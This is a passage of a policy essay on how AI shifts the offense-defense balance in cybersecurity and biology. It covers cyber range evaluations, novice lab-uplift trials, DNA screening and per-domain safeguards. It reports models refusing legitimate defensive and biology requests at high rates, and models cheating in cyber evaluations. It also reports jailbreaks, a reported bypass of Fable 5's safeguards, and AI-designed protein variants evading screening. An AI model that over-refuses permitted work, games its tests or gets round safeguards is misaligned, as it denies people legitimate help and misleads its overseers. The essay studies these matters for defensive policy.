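| 15 | 4.4% | 98.8% |
| 22 | 0.005% | 4.1% |
| 30 | 0.000002% | 0.02% |

With random variation, 15 defenses almost certainly fail, and it takes 22 to bring the risk of failure below 5 percent. But seven more defenses are few against 100,000 attackers, so this doesn't change Lohn's main conclusion that small additions to defense can offset enormous growth in the number of attacks.

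In Lohn's model, better attackers hurt defenders more than additional attackers do. His rule of thumb is that defenses are viable when nd/p − ln(M) is greater than 1. Doubling the number of attackers (M) adds only 0.7 to ln(M), but doubling p, the chance that an attempt breaks a defense, halves nd/p. The defender then needs twice as many defenses (n) or twice the detection rate (d) to compensate. AI may well increase both the number of attackers and their skill.

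The assumption that defenses are independent is also a strong one, since a single stolen administrator password can get an attacker past several of them at once. Lohn acknowledges that each defense may also slow down computers, annoy users or add expense, which limits how many an organisation can put up with.

### Organisations that do not keep up

An organisation that installs updates late is unlikely to have fifteen or more working defenses. Murphy and Stone call such organisations "trailing-edge". They also cite British government findings that only 40 percent of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Only 19 percent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the previous year.

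They argue that organisations will get away with this less often once AI makes each attack cheaper, because less attractive targets will then be worth attacking. Suppose a small company has a one in twenty chance of paying a $10,000 ransom. The attack is worth $500 on average, which would not pay for a week of a skilled hacker's time but would be a good return on $100 of computing.

Murphy and Stone also expect AI to help attackers develop exploits sooner, so slow organisations would have to become faster than today's best defenders just to stay safe. They doubt these organisations will speed up in time. Companies tend to raise security spending sharply only after they have been successfully attacked, and they rarely bear all the harm themselves, since much of it falls on customers when their data leaks.

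The problem is often worse in critical infrastructure, where operators may want to patch but be unable to. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the 2026 annual report of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that sectors such as energy have many old systems that nobody had meant to connect to the internet. Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell told ITPro that older operational systems may be difficult to patch or unable to support modern security controls.

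Patching alone would not be enough. The same NCSC report found that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began with an attack on a public-facing application, an attack on a remote-access service, phishing, or misuse of a valid account. Phishing and account misuse do not require a software flaw, so a tool that finds flaws does little to stop them.

AI may also find more flaws than organisations can deal with. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, expects a "patch wave", a rush of updates that organisations will have to install to fix problems that built up over years (iTnews, *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*). He predicted a painful period for companies that cannot use AI effectively for defense, followed by a far better situation overall (The Independent, *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*). This resembles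 OD-scaling, except that the early losses fall mostly on slow adopters.

### What tests of attack measure

The most detailed public measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. One of them is a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute timed experts on over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. It also limited models to 2.5 million tokens (units of text read or written) per task, so the results are comparable over time but understate what the models can do.

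In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, so the test can no longer measure its horizon precisely. A study by Lyptus Research found that attack capability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, a similar pace, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

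AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from looking around a company network to taking it over, and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. That version also completed "Cooling Tower", a range focused on operational technology (the systems that run physical equipment), in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither range had active defenders or penalized the models for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

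AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a later, harder range. Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive research, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The models started with network access but no login details, and had to obtain a scrambled copy of the password for the research network's main administrator account. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

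Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, the small company in the ransom example would be worth attacking, but the $168 covers only the computing for one part of an attack. A criminal would also have to get into the network, get around the safeguards that AISI had switched off, and collect the ransom.

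Zero Energy ran automated protection on its computers but had no security team to respond to incidents. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most real ones. A single error in setting up a router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines, bypassing defenses that Lohn's model would have counted separately.

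Help Net Security also reports that AISI saw the models form hypotheses, test them with experiments and build their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This weakens the claim that AI lacks the creativity for offense, but it does not settle Maschmeyer's point about deception, because the models had no security team to deceive.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, also said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

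Other tests give more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, found that success on challenges rated hard rose from 17 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent with GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested nine advanced models on a deliberately planted flaw, and they scored near the maximum. All nine scored zero on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. That was a single flaw, however, and Mozilla's results with Firefox show that a model can find many unknown flaws in mature code. Cheating can also inflate scores. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

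### The missing measurements of defense

The offense-defense balance depends on what both sides invest, so even a perfect attack score would not measure it. A cyber range keeps the defender's investment fixed and records how the attacker's success changes as models improve or get more computing power. To measure the balance, testers would have to vary the investment on both sides. For example, they could give a defender the same model and a budget to strengthen the network, then let the attacker try again. AISI's plan to add active defenses to its tests would be a first step.

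There is some evidence that the same skills help defenders. AISI used advanced models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. For less than £150 in tokens, one model found a five-step path that would let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding such a path takes much the same skills as an attack in a cyber range, so a high score on a range is partly evidence of how much a model could help a network's owner. The owner still needs engineers who can understand and fix the problem.

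The British government has tried this on a larger scale. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, two pilot schemes used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. This is better evidence than a count of discoveries because it includes repairs. But it is hard to compare with an attack score without knowing how many vulnerabilities remained, how serious they were, or whether the repairs took less time than an attacker would have needed.

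For software that many organisations use, a useful measure of defense would track the time from each flaw's discovery to a working patch, and the share of affected systems that had installed the patch after a day, a week and a year. Nobody appears to have published such a series to compare with AISI's time horizons. The British survey of update policies does not provide this data, and its two-week standard is now too slow for the NCSC. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours.

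### A browser and a water plant

Without a measurement of the balance, the best available approach is to look at how defense works for a particular system. A frequently updated browser has many of the advantages in Lohn's review. Its maker controls the code, employs security experts, and can run the best models on its own computers for as long as it likes. Because its fixes reach most users quickly, better tools for finding vulnerabilities should eventually help it more than they help attackers.

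An old controller in a water plant, the small computer that operates pumps and valves, has almost none of these advantages. Its known flaws can go unpatched for years, and it may be too old to run monitoring software. If a tool finds another flaw, the operator can do little except try to keep attackers from reaching the controller.

So the same model can make the browser safer and the controller less safe. AI can still help the plant, for example by finding a forgotten internet connection or watching the traffic around the controller. But the most dependable defense may need no AI. Haigh advises organisations to take old systems offline if they cannot scan, patch or monitor them effectively.

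The allocation rule would mean wide access for the browser and restricted access for the controller if it were applied to each system separately, but the same general model can probably search the code of both. Restricting the model would also delay the browser's defenders, unless they were among the trusted users. The restriction would protect the plant only briefly, because AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks. The plant's operator would have to disconnect or replace the controller in that time.

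## Biology: why attack is said to have the advantage

Amodei thinks attackers have the advantage in biology, as do Hendrycks and his co-authors. According to The Course Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt. 1*, it is not unusual to hear people in biosecurity call biology offense-dominant, though the essay argues that no domain has a single balance.

The argument starts from the way diseases spread. An attacker who releases a contagious pathogen does not have to reach every victim, because the victims infect one another. Defenders have to notice the outbreak, identify the cause, develop a vaccine or treatment, manufacture it and deliver it to a large share of the population. Software worms also spread on their own, but a fix can travel over the same network within hours, whereas health workers have to vaccinate people one at a time.

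### Five asymmetries

RAND, an American research organisation, published a longer version of the argument in August 2025. In *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, Casey Aveggio and three co-authors identify five asymmetries and conclude that biology currently favors the attacker. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarises the four that favor attack:

- Pathogens multiply exponentially after release, while defenders have to discover, test, approve, manufacture and distribute a countermeasure.
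- Synthesizing a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Vaccine doses, stockpiles and response staff cost billions, and the spending never ends.
- An attacker can pick one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or an engineered variant, and also picks the time and place. Defenders have to prepare for all of them, everywhere.
- An attacker can fail and try again, while a single failure of defense could be catastrophic.

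The fifth asymmetry, access to tools and knowledge, favors defense. Governments, research institutes and drug companies have more money and better facilities, and they can work openly with other scientists, while attackers have to hide their work. Turner describes this as a bare advantage, which could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI makes it easier to use.

RAND published the paper as a "perspective", a separate category from its research reports, and the subtitle gives its aim as identifying and describing "high-level asymmetries". The conclusion therefore seems to rest on expert judgement about broad features of the domain, not on a measured ratio of costs. The count of four asymmetries against one also doesn't show how large the attacker's advantage is, because any one of the five could outweigh the others.

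The cost comparison probably overstates that advantage, because it compares the price of making one pathogen with the price of a permanent defense against every pathogen. Garfinkel and Dafoe's ratio would instead count everything an attacker needs to succeed, including failed attempts and skilled people. Some defensive spending also has benefits outside a pandemic. A school that cleans its air to prepare for one should also have less flu every winter.

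The large number of possible pathogens allows what Garfinkel and Dafoe call gap exploitation. If each vaccine works against one pathogen, defenders can pay for many vaccines and still leave the attacker many pathogens to choose from. Broader defenses would reduce that choice, and AI may help to develop them. *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working* (Cara, 2026) reports on a vaccine that University of Cambridge scientists designed with AI to protect against many coronaviruses at once. In its first human trial, the vaccine appeared safe and produced an immune response to several of them. Such a trial does not show that a vaccine prevents disease, and this vaccine covers only one family of viruses.

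Attackers' freedom to fail also has limits, because a failed attempt can expose them to the police, just as each failed attempt in Lohn's model of cyberattacks risks detection. An outbreak that gets past the first defenses is not yet a catastrophe, because defenders may still be able to contain it. The risk that a pathogen will spread can also deter its use. The Course Correct describes a hypothetical state that never uses its biological weapons for fear of infecting its own people, though that fear would do little to restrain someone who wants to kill at random.

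### How much depends on response time

Whether defenders can contain an outbreak depends mostly on how fast it grows and how long they take to respond. Suppose, using invented numbers, that new cases of a disease double every four days and nothing slows them. In 100 days they would double 25 times, growing by a factor of 2^25, or about 34 million. A real outbreak would slow down before then, as people stayed at home and fewer were left to infect, but the damage would already be enormous.

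If defenders need 60 days to respond instead of 100, cases multiply about 33,000-fold, roughly a thousandth of the growth over 100 days. Some writers think modern vaccines have made such speed possible. War on the Rocks (2026) notes that scientists can design the code for an mRNA vaccine within hours of learning a pathogen's genetic sequence. aghuff, in *The Defender's Advantage*, argues that synthetic biology gives defenders a speed that attackers can't match, and cites the roughly 65 days in 2020 between the publication of the coronavirus's sequence and the first trial dose.

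At the hypothetical growth rate, though, cases would grow about 78,000-fold in 65 days. A first trial dose protects only one volunteer, and testing, manufacturing and delivery still have to follow. If design already takes only hours, AI will save little time unless it shortens these later stages.

Other defenses do not depend on knowing which pathogen is spreading. Suppose now that each case infects three others. At the same growth rate, each round of infection takes about 6.3 days. If measures already in place reduce the number of people each case infects to R, the number of new cases after t days has changed by a factor of

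R^(t / 6.3)

| Cut in transmission | People each case infects (R) | Change in new cases after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 34 million times as many |
| One third | 2 | 56,000 times as many |
| Half | 1.5 | 600 times as many |
| Two thirds | 1 | No growth |
| Three quarters | 0.75 | About a hundredth as many |

If the measures cut transmission by two thirds, each case infects only one other person and the outbreak stops growing, even if nobody has noticed it. A smaller cut still gives vaccine developers more time. If transmission is halved, cases take about 271 days to grow as much as they otherwise would in 100.

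Defenders can stop an outbreak from growing without protecting everyone. They have to cut transmission by at least 1 − 1/R, where R is the number of people each case would otherwise infect. That is two thirds if R is three but 90 percent if R is ten, and an attacker might choose the more contagious disease. Unprotected people can still fall ill. If an agent does not spread between people, there is no such threshold, and everyone at risk needs protection.

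Full coverage is one of Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions for defense to win eventually. In biology, it could mean that each case infects fewer than one other person on average, whatever the pathogen. Spending on measures such as air cleaning might then follow the pattern of OD-scaling, with modest returns at first and a decisive advantage for defenders once transmission falls below that threshold.

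RAND's *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* considers respirators, air cleaning, sealed safe zones, and detection networks that do not look for any particular pathogen. It tests these defenses against three hypothetical pathogens. The "fast" one spreads rapidly between people, the "silent" one infects much of the population before anyone shows symptoms, and the "saturating" one, as RAND describes it, multiplies and persists in the environment.

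They recommend larger stockpiles of respirators and air cleaners against the first two, a detection network for early warning of the silent one, and more research on safe zones for the third. The example above assumes that people catch the disease from one another, so its threshold would not apply to the saturating pathogen. Response time also matters for stockpiled respirators, because they protect people only after someone detects the outbreak and hands them out. Air cleaners that run all day work even before anyone notices an outbreak.

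Much of this defense does not exist yet on a useful scale. CGSR (2026), a security research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reported from a workshop that the technologies for a robust defense are now largely available but that nobody has combined them into a layered system. If so, attack has the advantage over the defenses countries have today, which mostly respond to an outbreak after it starts, but may not have it over the defenses they could build with existing technology. Calling biology offense-dominant is therefore unclear unless the writer specifies which defenses they mean.

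### What a novice gains from AI

CGSR expects AI to help defenders detect an attack, trace who was responsible and produce treatments quickly. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) argues that AI could also enable more sophisticated weapons, and that helping both sides complicates the usual understanding of the balance.

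The case for restricting AI in biology rests mainly on the fifth asymmetry, defenders' better access to tools and knowledge. If a model can give a novice the knowledge of a trained virologist, defenders lose part of their one advantage. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the help a person gets from a model beyond what the tools available without it provide.

Language models help novices a great deal on written biology tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without access to language models on problems that took up to 13 hours. Those with access were 4.16 times as accurate. They also did better than experts who could use only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

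Models often did better alone than with a novice. On a widely used test of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, experts averaged 22 percent, novices with AI scored 28 percent, and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. So the models contained knowledge that the novices did not know how to get out.

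A written test also can't show whether someone could do the work in a laboratory. This gap was the reason for the first large trial of that question, according to one of its researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly split 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff set goals but gave no instructions, and assessed the samples without knowing which group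 they came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This difference is far too small to support a conclusion. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

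Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, far higher than the rates it observed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The group with AI did better on most of the finer measures. It did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of its members reached the step. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made little difference or even slightly lowered the chance of success, but it probably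 did not triple it.

Some features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, and the researchers simplified some tasks and kept them separate. The trial may also have understated the benefit of AI, because participants could study only during sessions, had just four hours of training with AI, and used models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

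The age of the models matters because wrong advice was one reason they helped so little. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave quick answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that wrong advice was common, so the novices' lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. However, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so it is unknown how much the better advice would help a novice in the lab.

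Developers' own assessments do not settle this either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. That was a decision about how much uncertainty to accept, and the trial's weak result does not contradict it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of how well models interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still have weaknesses. The test is closer to laboratory work than written questions are, but it does not measure what a novice can do with a model's help.

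### Skill and motive

Skeptics have two main reasons to doubt that better advice would lead to more attacks. One is that the work takes practical skill. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions have been available for decades and that the hard part is carrying them out. Biologists learn to do this by failing repeatedly next to someone more experienced, as plumbers and surgeons do. Even moving a small amount of liquid correctly can take a student dozens of attempts.

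The trial gives this argument mixed support. Few novices finished the core tasks, with or without AI, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Perhaps people learn manual work better by watching it than by reading about it. But over half of the novices without AI grew cells successfully, a task that experts had expected to be hard for the reason Olvera gives. People can apparently learn at least some of this skill without a teacher.

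Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that an attacker has many ways to fail because every step must succeed. If there are seven steps and each has a 50 percent chance of success, the chance of completing them all is 0.8 percent. Olvera thinks AI helps substantially with only the first. Even if AI made that step certain to succeed, the overall chance would rise only to 1.6 percent.

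The same arithmetic gives a different answer if AI helps a little with every step. Multiplying each 50 percent chance by 1.42, the trial's estimate for a typical task, raises it to 71 percent. The chance of completing all seven steps then rises to about 9 percent, nearly 12 times as high as before. This is only an illustration, because the trial did not cover most of the steps in an attack and its estimate is very uncertain. Retrying has a similar effect. With two independent attempts at each step, an attacker has a 75 percent chance of passing each one and a 13 percent chance of passing all seven. But a novice may well make the same mistake twice, especially with no one to point it out.

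The other reason for doubt is that very few people want to carry out a biological attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, who studies global risks, as saying that the first question about terrorism should be why there is so little of it. Those who do want to commit terrorism rarely have the expertise for a biological attack. Amodei fears that AI will supply that expertise, and he worries that many people may have the motive.

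The two sides disagree mostly about how many people would make a serious attempt. If each attempt has Olvera's 0.8 percent chance of success, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but there is about a 54 percent chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds. The rarity of past attacks suggests that serious attempts are also rare. However, it cannot show how many people never tried because they knew they lacked the skill, and those are the people whose behavior AI might change. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is so far no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own. Such an agent would be a different danger from a person using a chatbot.

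### Screening orders for DNA

An attacker may also need to buy DNA, which gives defenders a chance to step in before anything spreads. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. AI protein-design tools can weaken this check because they can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar but the protein still works in theory.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether screening software could catch AI-generated variants of hazardous proteins. They generated more than 75,000 variants, and the software missed thousands of them, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The researchers then worked with four DNA synthesis companies to develop updates for the software,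 as *The Paraphrase Project* describes. GlobalSpec, a trade publication, reported that the updated tools caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences.

The study tested computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would work. If many would not, the original gap was less dangerous than the number of missed variants suggests.

The episode was much like one in which researchers find a software flaw before attackers do. The same AI tools that created the gap helped defenders find it, and the defenders had a fix ready before they published. Defense in biology is therefore not always slow, since this defense is itself software. As with other software, the fix protects only the companies that install it, and it does not help a company that does not screen its orders. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Biosecurity experts gave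 them "tempered praise", according to a *Science* article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

The next gap in screening may be harder to close. The researchers started from proteins already known to be dangerous, so they knew what the software should have caught. Software cannot check for resemblance to a protein that nobody has seen, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' reactions for journalists, saw predicting dangerous proteins that do not exist yet as a significant challenge.

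Many of the design tools are already public. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reviewed more than 1,100 publicly available biological AI tools and analysed 57 of the most advanced in detail. They rated 13 of those "red", their highest level of concern, and many of the riskiest were fully open source. If biology is offense-dominant, the allocation rule would concentrate access to such tools, but it comes too late for those that people have already downloaded and can restrict only future tools and the data for training them.

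Broad restrictions would also hurt defenders, whose one advantage, in tools and knowledge, comes partly from open science. A RAND researcher interviewed in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) suggested restricting only the data most useful for misuse and giving legitimate scientists tiered access to it. This narrower restriction would leave most biological research open, provided someone can identify the dangerous data in advance.

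## Setting different access rules within one AI model

To spread AI for cybersecurity while limiting AI for the most dangerous biology, a developer has to release the two capabilities separately. This is difficult with a general-purpose model, because training adjusts one large set of parameters that the model uses for everything it does. In an ordinary model, nobody can pick out the parameters used to find software flaws and publish only those.

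The developer may not have aimed for both capabilities. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called the model the strongest in the world at cybersecurity. It also reported that Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The company had not explicitly trained them for this task.

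Filters can separate the domains while a model runs only on its developer's servers, but once its weights are openly released, any separation has to be built into the model itself.

### Filters on a hosted model

Developers usually restrict a hosted model with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those in restricted areas. Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, has separate classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request or answer, a less capable model responds instead. Anthropic considers this fallback much better for the user than a refusal.

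With separate classifiers, a company can be stricter in one domain than in another. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual-use work includes breaking into a client's network to test it. Professionals do this every day, but the company expects to block it until it can better limit access to people it trusts.
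- Low-risk dual-use work includes scanning systems that are open to the public. Many of these requests get through, but the classifiers still block a large fraction.
- Benign work includes installing patches, repairing known flaws and investigating incidents. The classifiers should allow it.

Searching for new flaws can fall into either of the two dual-use groups. Fable 5 is allowed to look for flaws that other widely available models could find, but the classifiers should stop it from finding those that only it can. This rule applies Shevlane and Dafoe's question, whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, to each request. It limits the extra help Fable 5 gives attackers, but it also denies defenders the searches that would help them most. The line has to move whenever another company releases a better model.

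Anthropic was much stricter in biology. It judged that misuse could be catastrophic but did not want to delay the model for everyone else, so it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent, mostly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. The classifiers still block requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

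Classifiers sometimes miss dangerous requests and block harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore sets a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but blocks more harmless ones. Fable 5's margin for cybersecurity was much wider than any earlier model's.

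Users can also try to get past the classifiers with unusual prompts, known as jailbreaks. Most jailbreaks unlock one narrow behavior, while a universal one would unlock a whole class of behaviors. Participants in a public bounty programme found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though AISI made progress towards one in a short test before launch. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent them all, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale.

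On June 12, 2026, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. The order barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Fable 5 returned on July 1. According to Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the matter, several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

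Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reported that cybersecurity experts thought the restriction could backfire. The restriction also affected uses far beyond cybersecurity because the government's order applied to the whole model, although Anthropic could set its classifiers separately for each domain.

### Different versions for different users

Because the classifiers are separate from the model, a company can switch one off and leave the others on. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and at launch only a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies could use it. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives biologists more permissive safeguards.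 A vaccine researcher can get help with viruses without getting help with breaking into networks. Anthropic has probably come closer than any other developer to setting access separately for each domain.

The arrangement gives users less privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. The developer also has to decide whom to trust, and a trusted user can still misuse the model or let someone else use it.

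OpenAI has gone further by changing the model itself. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI trained further for defensive work. This version refuses fewer security requests and can analyze compiled software, the form in which most programs reach their users. OpenAI reserved it for the highest tiers of its trusted access programme. For the next generation, OpenAI recommended that most security teams use the general GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and gave the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber a separate role. OpenAI also has a specialised model for biology, GPT-Rosalind.

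A model fine-tuned for one domain still retains knowledge of others. GPT-5.4-Cyber was built from GPT-5.4, so it probably retains most of that model's knowledge of biology. Publishing its weights would therefore release much more than a security tool. A model trained only on protein sequences can't attack software, because its training data contained no computer programs, but it also can't do the general reasoning that makes large language models useful.

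### How often legitimate users are blocked

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's classifiers interrupted fewer than 5 percent of sessions. A security team cannot infer from this figure how often the classifiers will interrupt its work, because most sessions do not involve security. If 3 percent of sessions concerned security and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, the overall rate would be only 3 percent. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief said that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards significantly more often than one would expect from the 5 percent figure. Anthropic tells cybersecurity users to expect high fallback rates.

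The best data from real defenders are on three models from 2024, so they do not show current refusal rates. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests that students made to AI models while defending computer systems in an American competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused or gave only vague help on 12.2 percent of them. The rate was 34.3 percent for analyzing malware and 43.8 percent for hardening a system, which means closing its weak points before an attack.

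The models refused 30.5 percent of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of other requests. They also refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students said they were authorised or on the defending team, compared with 11.6 percent of the rest. When the researchers removed these explanations from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7 percent. The models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who make them too. A developer therefore needs some way to verify users outside the conversation. Campbell and colleagues also point out that a person can reword a refused request, while an automated defender may fail and leave the system exposed.

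Biologists face similar problems with newer models. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from AI companies' filters, which blocked the task before the model processed it. For example, filters blocked 40 percent of routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, while the model itself refused only 4 percent.

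The test was deliberately hard, because the routine tasks often contained alarming words and the hazards were hard to see. Wintermute and colleagues do not claim that a model should accept every routine task, since some have dual uses. But the result suggests that the filters respond mostly to the wording of a request. In the few runs where models could reason about the biology, they sometimes recognised hazards that the filters had missed.

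One measure of a safeguard, Youden's J, is the share of dangerous requests it refuses minus the share of legitimate requests it refuses. J is 1 for a perfect safeguard and 0 for one that refuses both kinds equally often. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) found that 19 leading models refused between 0.1 and 94.6 percent of identical biology prompts. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than earlier versions without getting better at detecting dual-use requests.

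A stricter safeguard is not always more accurate, so developers may be able to reduce false refusals without letting more dangerous requests through. *BioTIER* (2026), which compared 52 models, found that a model can refuse more requests in high-risk areas of biology without refusing more elsewhere in the field. Until safeguards improve, false refusals will mainly harm defenders who use mainstream models. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, a false refusal reduces the defender's effective investment but does not affect an attacker who uses an unrestricted model.

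### Judging an open release by its worst domain

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave such filters out, so before publishing one, the developer has to ask what it could do if someone tried to make it dangerous. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before publishing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models.

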